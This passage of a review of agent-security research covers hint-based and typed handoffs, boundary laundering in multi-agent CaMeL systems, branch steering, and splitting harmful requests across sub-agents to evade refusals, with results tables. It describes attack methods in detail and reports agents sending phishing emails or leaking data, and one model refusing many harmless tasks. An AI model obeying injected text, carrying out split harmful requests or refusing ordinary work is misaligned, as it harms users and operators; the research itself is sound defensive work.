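One hint might name a function that fails, and another, a few steps later, might give the result it should have returned. The Explore Agent never has to summarise the whole report, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter. Hu and colleagues used the same design for several kinds of work, with a limit of 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 elsewhere.

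They tested bug fixing on SWE-bench-injected, their set of 232 bugs and injected instructions, which they also used to test strict separation. They used 60 tasks involving customer records and finance from another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent.

| Test | Utility, undefended | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
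| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Slack tasks within AgentDojo | 90.5% | 66.7% | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Under strict separation the agent fixed none of these bugs, but a few short hints restored full performance. Twin Agent fixed three more bugs than the undefended agent, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

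The number of Slack tasks completed in AgentDojo fell from 19 of 21 to 14, but gains in the other three environments made up for this in the overall figure. Hu and colleagues don't explain the loss, but some Slack tasks may need more detail than fits in 200 characters. Even among ordinary attacks, two of the 60 on DecodingTrust-Agent still worked with each model.

With hints of 50 or 100 characters, fixing a bug cost about twice as much as with the undefended agent, because two agents have to follow the whole task.

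### Attacking the hints

The case for Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that an attacker will struggle to find a short message that both gets past the detector and persuades the Safe Agent to do harm. Hu and colleagues base this assumption on their observation that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long.

Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack. To attack the Safe Agent, they had another model write a hostile hint and revise it for up to 100 rounds. The attacking model was given the detector's instructions and, after each round, the Safe Agent's response. They repeated the process ten times for each of two goals, deleting a file and adding a secret code to a file, which gave them 20 hints. To take control of the Explore Agent, they added an instruction to the bug report to copy one of these hints word for word.

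The Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In tests of a single step, none of the 20 hints made the Safe Agent take the harmful action. The results were worse in full repairs, which take many steps. Hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 full runs, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted, a success rate of 4.7% across all 232 runs.

In one of the 11 runs, the hint described a false bug rather than giving an order. A file supposedly failed to load because a certain piece of text was missing from the end. The Safe Agent inspected the project, searched for evidence and eventually added the text. A bug-fixing agent needs hints of this kind, so a detector can't reject them all without making the system useless.

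Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none worked again. They conclude that the successes were random. At a 4.7% success rate, we would expect two or three successes in 55 reruns, so getting none is a little surprising but could be luck. Randomness gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each hostile bug report has an independent 4.7% chance of success, 15 reports give the attacker a better than even chance, and anyone can file a report on many public projects.

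A more determined attacker might succeed more than 4.7% of the time. The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent does, so a compromised Explore Agent could use later hints to address the Safe Agent's doubts. Hu and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack because it would have cost too much.

The 100-character limit also applies to each hint, not to the whole task, so a captured Explore Agent could send 2,000 characters over 20 steps. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can piece together an instruction from fragments in separate tool outputs and act on it. However, the attack relied on long filler text, and one recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, resisted it. Limiting the total length would close this gap but might leave too little room for a long repair.

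Hu and colleagues also varied the length limit from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs in a small test on 20 of them, but they also made attacks more successful. The detector and the warning to the Safe Agent each reduced the risk, and they worked best together. The right limit depends on the model, the detector and the job, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

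### Misleading handoffs that follow the rules

Restricting the form of a handoff doesn't make its contents true. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the quarantined agent fill in a valid handoff with misleading information.

In bug fixing, an attacker could make the quarantined agent point to the code that checks passwords and falsely label it as incorrect conditional logic. The planner would then propose three repairs for a problem that doesn't exist. The judge has also seen the hostile report, so the attacker might influence which plan it picks. The attacker can't write the new code or tell the privileged agent to add a back door, but they can direct it to sensitive code and give it a reason to change that code.

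Nobody knows how often this would work. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing test, an attack succeeded only if an unwanted file appeared in the finished repair. A handoff that led the agent to weaken a password check would have counted as a failed attack. The 0% attack success rate is good evidence that injected commands don't get through, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve with well-chosen line numbers.

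Existing tests can catch some bad repairs, and a human reviewer can compare the change with the original report. The review is easier with a typed handoff than with free text, because the reviewer can open each stretch of code the handoff lists and check whether the report gives any reason to change it.

### Choosing between a guarantee and more completed work

The two groups tested bug fixing with the same model, GPT-5.2, on overlapping selections from one benchmark, so their results can be roughly compared. Utility fell from 68.3% to 45.0% with the typed handoff but stayed at about 62% with short hints.

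In return for that loss, a typed handoff gives protection that doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. An attacker who submits a thousand hostile bug reports still can't send a sentence through a channel that carries only numbers and fixed choices, provided the developer has limited their ranges and the software enforces the format. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent has no such guarantee and that a stronger attack might defeat it. A developer would also have to repeat the adaptive tests whenever the model changed, because GPT-5.2's resistance to short attacks is weak evidence that its successor will resist them.

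The better choice depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If an agent works in a sealed copy of a project and a maintainer reads every repair before accepting it, an occasional bad repair may be acceptable in exchange for fixing many more bugs. If the agent can change a live system or send money without review, even a 4.7% success rate is far too high. A developer could also combine the designs by using a typed handoff for every task and allowing hints only while the agent's actions are easy to undo, though neither group has tested this.

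## If every agent is secure on its own, is the whole system secure?

A system can be insecure even if every agent in it is secure on its own. A design such as CaMeL protects an agent from the data its tools return, but it trusts the requests of the agent's user. In a system of several agents, a sub-agent's user is usually another agent, which may copy text from a web page or a database into its request. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this gap to take over a system in which CaMeL protected every agent. They also proved that the gap exists in most systems of this kind, and built an extension of CaMeL to close it.

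### Control-flow integrity in one agent and in a hierarchy

Peters-Gill and colleagues study hierarchies in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools. The human user talks only to the orchestrator at the top. Every other agent has one parent, to which it returns its answer.

An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of its tools. The plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier tools return. Untrusted data therefore cannot add actions to the plan.

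A hierarchy of agents has control-flow integrity if the tool calls of all its agents, taken together, follow a plan of this kind. The trusted request is the one the human typed to the top-level agent.

A sub-agent can meet the first definition while the system fails the second. An agent with CaMeL makes its plan from a message *m*:

*plan* = *P*(*m*)

CaMeL ensures that the data an agent later reads cannot change the plan *P*(*m*) it made from the message *m*. The orchestrator's *m* is the human's request *u*, while a sub-agent's *m* is whatever its parent wrote. If the parent built that message from *u* and data *d* returned by a tool, the sub-agent's plan is *P*(*m*(*u*, *d*)), and whoever wrote *d* can influence it.

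### How three protected agents leaked a list of applicants

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. Each agent ran CaMeL without policies and used GPT-5.2 for both of its models. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack summary of all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

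The orchestrator's program looked roughly like this:

```
records = database_agent("Get all the job applicant records")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these records", records)
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

1. The database agent's privileged model writes a program that queries the applicant table. It never sees the records, so the planted instruction can't change the program.
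2. The records return to the orchestrator as the value of a variable. The orchestrator's privileged model has already written its program and can't see the value either.
3. The quarantined model summarises the records, and the planted instruction ends up in the summary.
4. The orchestrator's program joins the summary to the request for a Slack message and sends both to the notification agent as one piece of text.
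5. The notification agent's privileged model reads all of this as its user's request. It writes a program that sends the Slack message and then the email.

| Agent | Plan without the attack | Plan with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Get records, summarise them, call the notification agent | The same |
| Database agent | Query the applicant table | The same |
| Notification agent | Send a Slack message to Julie | Send a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker |

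Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. The summary was untrusted data in the orchestrator and became a trusted instruction when it reached the notification agent. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, described the same weakness a year earlier, calling agents confused deputies that launder one another's malicious data.

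Switching on CaMeL's policies separately in each agent would probably not have stopped the email. The notification agent's privileged model had copied the applicants' details into its program as ordinary text. The agent's interpreter would have treated that text as coming from the user, so a policy against emailing private data to outsiders would not have applied to it.

### An attack that individual protection stops

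Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks on the whole system. Naik and colleagues' OMNI-LEAK attack used a poisoned database record to steal Social Security numbers from an office system of AI agents. When Peters-Gill and colleagues protected every agent in that system with CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every ordinary question correctly.

OMNI-LEAK works only if the database agent queries a second, private table. With CaMeL, the agent writes its program before it reads the poisoned record, so the record can't add that query. In the applicant attack, the user had already asked for the private data, so the attacker needed only one extra action from a later agent.

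Five trials are weak evidence by themselves. Some older models seldom leaked the numbers even with no protection, so five failed attacks in a row would not be surprising without CaMeL. The reason the attack fails is more convincing, but it holds only while the orchestrator doesn't send the database agent's answer back to that agent in a new request.

### Why the guarantee fails in general

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even when every agent has control-flow integrity on its own. The proof relies on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

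- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and report the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call one and then call the other with input that depends on the first result. Either tool may be a sub-agent, and the agent may call the same one twice.

An agent in the hierarchy that can read web pages has a parent or a sub-agent, because the hierarchy contains at least one other agent.

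If an agent has a sub-agent, someone can ask the agent to read a page and then give the sub-agent a request based on it. The sub-agent then plans from a message that contains text from the page.

If the web agent has a parent agent, someone can ask the parent to have the web agent read a page and report back, then call it again with a request based on that report. The web agent's privileged model never sees the page during the first call, but in the second it receives the page's text as its user's request. Data that the agent fetched itself can therefore take control of it in the second call.

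The theorem shows that at least one request leaves the system open to influence from untrusted data. It doesn't show how often users make such requests, or how often a model that reads hostile text will obey it. A developer can't guarantee that the whole system is secure, but the risk in practice could still be small.

### When the assumption doesn't hold

Peters-Gill and colleagues call their assumption mild. It is mild for a general-purpose assistant, because people use an orchestrator largely so that one agent can work with what another has found. But a developer can make the assumption false by giving up some of that flexibility.

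If each sub-agent accepts only fixed commands written by the developer, such as "send the stored summary to Julie", untrusted data might still influence which command the parent chooses, but it can't create a new one. The proof relies on a message that can carry the attacker's own words to the sub-agent's privileged model, which a fixed command can't do. Any details that vary, such as the summary itself, would have to be passed as opaque variables.

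Restricting what a sub-agent can return also helps. In *APPA* (2026), an agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted content, and the copy can return its result only in a restricted format. If the format allows only numbers and fixed choices, as in the typed handoffs described earlier, the original agent receives no hostile text to pass on.

A developer could also forbid agents from passing tool results to one another. The orchestrator would write every sub-agent's request from the human's words alone and show the answers directly to the human. No untrusted text would reach a privileged model, so protecting each agent would protect the system. This would work for a request to see today's meetings and unread messages, but not for sending Julie the applicant summary, because the notification agent needs what the database agent found.

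### How multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data

Multi-CaMeL, the extension that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, lets agents pass on tool results but keeps the results out of their instructions. A parent's call to a sub-agent has two parts:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The sub-agent's privileged model receives the message, which mentions a variable called "summary". The model writes a program that fetches the variable when needed, but does not see its contents.

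In one of the researchers' test runs, a user asked which sensors on an industrial chiller might reveal an overheating compressor. The orchestrator requested the chiller's sensors from one agent, which returned a list of 12. It then passed the list as a variable to a second agent, which specialised in machine failures. The second agent's privileged model planned the comparison without reading the list, and the system identified 10 sensors as possibly relevant.

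The parent's privileged model is told to put anything that came from a tool into the variables, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model following that instruction. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from, and Multi-CaMeL's version blocks any call to a sub-agent if the message depends on a tool's output. It also passes each variable's provenance to the sub-agent, so that policy checks there can still detect private data. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue more generally in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it on, so a limit on who may receive it must apply to every agent that later handles it.

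This restores control-flow integrity because the agents' programs combine into one large program, every part of which came from a privileged model that had read only trusted text. We get that program by replacing each call to a sub-agent in the orchestrator's program with the program that the sub-agent writes, and continuing down to the bottom of the hierarchy.

Multi-CaMeL depends more heavily on the interpreter than CaMeL does. In a single agent, a mistake in tracking data might let a bad value past a policy, but the value still can't reach the privileged model. Between agents, the same mistake could put hostile text into another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking, where a condition can influence a variable without leaving a record. Multi-CaMeL avoids another flaw, the leaky retry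 loop, because it doesn't retry failed programs.

They don't discuss a third flaw, which is that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. This flaw matters more because the orchestrator built its message to the notification agent that way. Anyone who deploys multi-CaMeL should check that the interpreter rejects such a message.

### Attacks in MultiAgentDojo

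Peters-Gill and colleagues created the MultiAgentDojo benchmark by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and adding an orchestrator. The orchestrator for office work, for example, has an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. The benchmark contains 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The researchers ran every combination with five models and three levels of protection.

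| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately prevented nearly all the successful attacks. The percentages correspond to about 610 successes in 4,745 runs without CaMeL and 9 with CaMeL in each agent. All nine involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. If the two designs were equally secure, the chance that all nine successes would occur under the same design is 1 in 256, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

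In one of the nine cases, a user asked the system to read two people's websites and send them feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as orchestrator, wrote a program that pasted the full text of each site into its message to the Slack agent, labelled as feedback. One site contained an instruction to send a malicious link to someone else, and the Slack agent added that step to its plan.

These figures probably understate the danger of boundary laundering, because the attacks used AgentDojo's standard wording, which wasn't designed to pass from one agent to another. An attacker who knew how the system worked could choose a task whose results the orchestrator passes on, and write text likely to remain in a summary.

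GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL has the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this score as proof of immunity, because the contestants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe adapted their attacks and broke all 13 models.

### The cost in completed tasks

Dividing the tools among agents did not by itself make the tasks harder. Without CaMeL, the five models completed an average of 67.7% of tasks as single agents and 67.6% as teams. Adding CaMeL reduced task completion much more than dividing the tools did.

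Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, using the 112 tasks they judged possible to complete. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the benchmark as a set of more than 140 questions about industrial equipment, with four specialised agents to answer them. Neither of these utility tests included attacks.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
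|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |
| Average | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% |

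Most of the loss came from CaMeL itself, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss from multi-CaMeL as modest. That additional loss averaged only 3.2 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, but it averaged 8.7 points on MultiAgentDojo, about a fifth of the tasks that the individually protected systems had completed. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss on MultiAgentDojo was more than a third of those tasks.

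Stronger models generally lost less performance, though not consistently. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of protection. But on AssetOpsBench, its score fell 20.5 points with multi-CaMeL, compared with 8.0 for GPT-5.5.

Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the dates or machine in the request and returned data for different dates or a different machine. An ordinary orchestrator might have noticed the mismatch when it read the answer, but the program continued.

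Even some completed tasks were of doubtful value. When multi-CaMeL blocked an attack in the website task, the researchers counted the task as completed, although the privileged model had written the feedback in the orchestrator's program without seeing either site. The feedback praised the "clean design" of a page that contained only one sentence, an email address and the attack.

### Branch steering

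Under multi-CaMeL, hostile data can still determine which of a plan's existing branches runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its plan has to include branches for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent then follows its cookie branch, clicks the notice and lands on the attacker's site.

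*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 such attacks on single agents. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' CaMeL agent, which had no policies. Control-flow integrity therefore gave almost no protection.

Zingrillo and colleagues then built COBRA, which limits the websites, tools and input values that each branch may use. The privileged model sets these limits before the agent sees any untrusted content, and ordinary software checks every outgoing request against them. COBRA stopped every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of utility. An attacker can still choose which branch the agent takes, so security depends on whether the limits match what the user meant to allow.

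Nobody has tested branch steering in a hierarchy, where it could be worse. If an orchestrator's plan has four branches and each one calls a sub-agent whose plan also has four, hostile data can steer the system down any of 16 paths. MultiAgentDojo is a weak test of this risk because its tasks come from AgentDojo, where CaMeL's plans had about four branches on average, while Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer tasks had about 40.

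Garby and colleagues' interpreter enforces a stricter property called noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted data must not change anything the agent visibly does, which rules out branch steering. It also rules out legitimate requests such as paying an invoice only if it is overdue, unless the plan declares an exception.

### Policies that nobody has tested

Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's policies off in all their experiments, because any result would have depended on which policies they chose. The successful defence in the website task shows why policies matter. The orchestrator's program used the quarantined model to find an email address on one of the sites, and the Slack agent then invited that address to the company's workspace. Anyone who could edit the site could have replaced the address with their own and joined the workspace, without adding any action to the plan.

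Multi-CaMeL preserves the provenance a policy would need to stop this, but policies would probably reduce utility further, as they did in Garby and colleagues' tests of single agents. Restrictions can also spread between agents in a team. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using five agents and tasks of 20 tool calls each. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, the simulation treated everything that agent did afterwards as sensitive.

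With four sensitive calls per task, routing all messages through an orchestrator restricted about 5 percentage points more of the calls than the task required. This was the worst of the four standard layouts tested. Connecting every agent directly to every other avoided the extra restrictions but left many more connections to monitor. Grouping the sensitive tools on a few agents also helped, but no layout removed the problem.

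The simulation used no language models, and CaMeL tracks individual values instead of marking a whole agent as sensitive. Multi-CaMeL should therefore lose less than these figures suggest, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Systems that are not hierarchies

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend it to agents with several parents if each call started a fresh conversation. Otherwise, text from one parent's task could remain in the agent's context when the next parent called it.

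Agents that message one another freely or share a memory are harder to protect, because there may be no single trusted request and no clear place to separate instructions from data. Agents in group chats work this way, as did the ServiceNow agents that recruited one another from a shared team.

Shared memory can hide where text came from, even when there is only one agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker, because it had stored the hostile text alongside the user's preferences and gave both the same authority. The paper argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security in the surrounding system, which in this case would mean recording who supplied each memory.

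### Attacks divided among agents

An attacker can also divide an attack into parts that look harmless separately. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied a case in which one part is a phrase in the user's request and the other is a hidden change to the instructions of one remote agent, perhaps one from an outside company. The attacker intends the harmful behaviour to appear only when the orchestrator sends the phrase to the altered agent.

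With three small models, these attacks succeeded 23% to 33% of the time on average. The rate rose to 60% to 65% after the researchers optimised where to place the two parts and how likely the phrase was to reach the altered agent. Filters that examined one message at a time missed most of the optimised attacks. In some tests, though, the altered agent misbehaved in 40% or 50% of runs without the phrase, so the two parts were not fully separate. Arif and colleagues also used a simplified model of how an orchestrator assigns work and counted an attack as successful when a marker word appeared, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against real products.

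Multi-CaMeL isn't designed to stop this kind of attack, because it trusts both the user's request and the agent's own instructions, which contain the two parts of the attack. A monitor that follows information through the whole system has a better chance. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes one that combines the messages, tool calls and earlier decisions of all the agents into a single graph and looks for paths from untrusted sources to dangerous actions. The monitor relies on language models to interpret the messages, so it can reach different decisions about the same attack on different runs.

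## Does splitting a task make harmful requests easier to carry out?

Splitting a task can make a harmful request easier to carry out, because an agent that sees only one step may not recognise what the step is for. Here the attacker is the user, and multi-CaMeL and most other defences against prompt injection treat the user's requests as trusted. The main obstacle is the model's training to refuse, which works best when the model can see what the user wants. How much protection a split removes depends on the model, the kind of work and who does the splitting.

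### How a harmful purpose disappears

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, give the example of a user who wants to trick a company manager into revealing confidential project details. The user asks for an email that poses as a vendor and mentions an invented meeting. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. The researchers then used GPT-4o as an orchestrator with four specialists, each limited to one kind of browser action. The orchestrator gave four instructions:

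1. Fill in the recipient's address.
2. Fill in the subject line.
3. Fill in the body of the email, which the orchestrator had written.
4. Click "Send".

No agent refused. Each specialist started every instruction with a fresh context window containing only what the orchestrator had sent. The specialist that filled in the message body therefore saw a polite request for project details ahead of a meeting. It couldn't tell that the sender was an impostor or that there was no meeting, because only the user's request revealed this.

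The orchestrator had read the whole request, so missing information doesn't explain why it went ahead. Hagag and colleagues suggest that orchestrators divide tasks without judging whether the tasks are safe. The orchestrator had instructions to choose the next specialist, but no agent in the study had instructions to look out for harm, so any refusal had to come from the model's training.

### Thirteen designs in three environments

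Hagag and colleagues adapted three existing tests in which a user directly asks for something harmful. They used 100 harmful browser tasks, 44 harmful desktop tasks and 160 requests for malicious code, along with legitimate tasks of each kind. They compared a single agent with 12 teams that differed in how they divided the work, how the agents communicated and what the agents could remember. They did not test indirect prompt injection, so the results don't show how well splitting a task protects against outsiders.

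Each harmful task had one of four outcomes: the system refused while planning, refused after the orchestrator had handed out work, did something harmful without finishing, or completed the task. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and leaves out the third outcome.

| System | Browser: refused at planning | Browser: refused later | Browser: completed | Code: refused at planning | Code: refused later | Code: completed | Desktop: completed |
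|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 84.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| One executor, general plan | 94.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 53.1% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 47.5% | 13.8% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 82.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Two specialists | 40.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 14.4% | 35.6% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
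| Three specialists | 43.0% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 13.8% | 38.8% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Four specialists | 45.0% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

On browser tasks, splitting the work between two specialists made the system less safe, while delegating it to a single executor did not and may have made it safer. An orchestrator with one executor and a general plan refused 94% of the harmful requests, but an orchestrator with two specialists refused only 40% of them. The two-specialist team did something harmful in 58% of tasks, including those it didn't finish, compared with 24% for the single agent.

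The specialists were also slightly better at legitimate browser work, completing 40 or 41 of 42 tasks, while the single agent completed 39. A developer who tested only legitimate tasks would see no reason to avoid using specialists.

### Why code and desktop tasks gave different results

On code tasks, every team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, even when the orchestrator had only one executor. But the sub-agents also refused much more often than on browser tasks. In teams with two specialists, they stopped about 42% of the code tasks that got past the orchestrator, compared with about 3% of the browser tasks. This is probably because an instruction to write part of a malicious program reveals more about its purpose than an instruction to click a button.

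Harmful completions fell from 25.6% to 17.5% as the number of code specialists rose from two to four. Hagag and colleagues suggest that overlapping tools may have helped, since several specialists could run Python and might have caught what others missed. The specialists also completed fewer legitimate tasks (38% to 48%) than the single agent (58%).

On the desktop, four specialists completed four of the 44 harmful tasks and the single agent completed two, which is too small a difference to mean much. Hagag and colleagues think the effect was small because individual clicks and keystrokes carry little meaning. That explanation is hard to accept, since a specialist should find it harder to recognise harm in a meaningless click, which would make the effect larger. A more likely reason seems to be that the orchestrators refused about as often as the single agent. GPT-4o was also poor at desktop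 work, completing at most one of 50 legitimate tasks in any design.

### What communication and shared memory changed

Hagag and colleagues also connected four specialists in three ways: through an orchestrator (a star), in a fixed order (a chain), and with every agent free to delegate to any other (a mesh).

| GPT-4o system | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Code: harmful tasks completed | Desktop: harmful tasks completed |
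|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous arrangement for browser tasks but the safest team for code and desktop tasks. Mesh agents can see the whole goal, which may explain why they refused so many browser requests. But the mesh did no better than the star on code, so seeing the goal isn't always enough. The code chain ran from design to writing, review and testing. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

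Sharing memory didn't reliably help either. When every agent could see the others' actions and reasoning, harmful completions rose from 31% to 33% in the browser star and from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh, but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the code mesh. The browser star's specialists could now see what the team was doing but still refused only 2% of tasks, so missing context is only part of the problem. A model that has the context may still treat its own step as harmless.

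Across the three environments, 27 of the 36 GPT-4o teams completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, seven completed fewer and two completed the same number. Splitting the task usually made GPT-4o easier to misuse, but the results give no rule for choosing a safe design.

### What stronger models changed

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of design. These are the harmful browser tasks each model completed:

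| Model | One agent | One executor, general plan | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 21% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 29% | 42% | 35% |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. GPT-5.4 also completed almost none of the code tasks. Newer models tend to refuse more reliably, so splitting a task among them will probably reduce safety much less than the GPT-4o results suggest.

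One exception was GPT-5.4 on the desktop, which completed 11.4% of harmful tasks alone and 15.9% with one executor, though this is a difference of only two tasks. Another was in partly completed tasks, which completion rates leave out. In the browser, an executor with a detailed plan took some harmful action without finishing the task in 25% of cases, compared with 3% for the single agent.

GPT-5.4 also made nearly all its refusals at the planning stage, before any sub-agent had work to do. Refusing at that stage works when the harm is visible in the user's request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary requests, such as forwarding a document, where the document might contain confidential passwords or a link might lead to a fraudulent site. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of 300 tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when it worked as a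 sub-agent under a GPT-5 orchestrator. The multi-agent team could take up to 25 steps and the single agent only 15, which may account for some of the increase.

A smaller test gives better evidence that the division itself was responsible. Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused alone but never refused as a sub-agent. Given the original requests again, Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them. Given the orchestrator's full list of subtasks instead, it caused harm in 79.1%. Sonnet saw all the steps together, so the orchestrator's rewording must have removed information that Sonnet needed to recognise the harm. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates the size of the effect but doesn't change its direction.

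### When the attacker does the splitting

Even a strong orchestrator can't refuse a harmful request that it never sees in full. An attacker can split the task outside the system and send each part in a new conversation, so that the model, like a browser specialist, sees only one part.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested the effect of splitting on 253 harmful tasks, using GPT-4o to divide each into three to nine steps. They cleared the conversation between steps but kept the agent's changes to files and databases. Six of the seven agents, including ones using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the steps one at a time, these six refused at least one step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. They completed 43% to 68% of the divided tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones.

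GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are newer than GPT-5.4, so better refusal training has not solved the problem. But besides splitting the tasks, Kothamasu and colleagues told GPT-4o to disguise the steps, for example by putting a harmful value in a file so that a later instruction could refer to it without stating it. An ordinary orchestrator has no reason to do this, so their figures probably overstate how much splitting alone makes harmful requests easier to carry out.

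Attackers have combined the two methods by building their own orchestrators. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software used Claude to split attacks into technical tasks for sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, so we can't tell how much splitting the attacks contributed. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker its investigators had examined.

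### Hiding text and recognising harm

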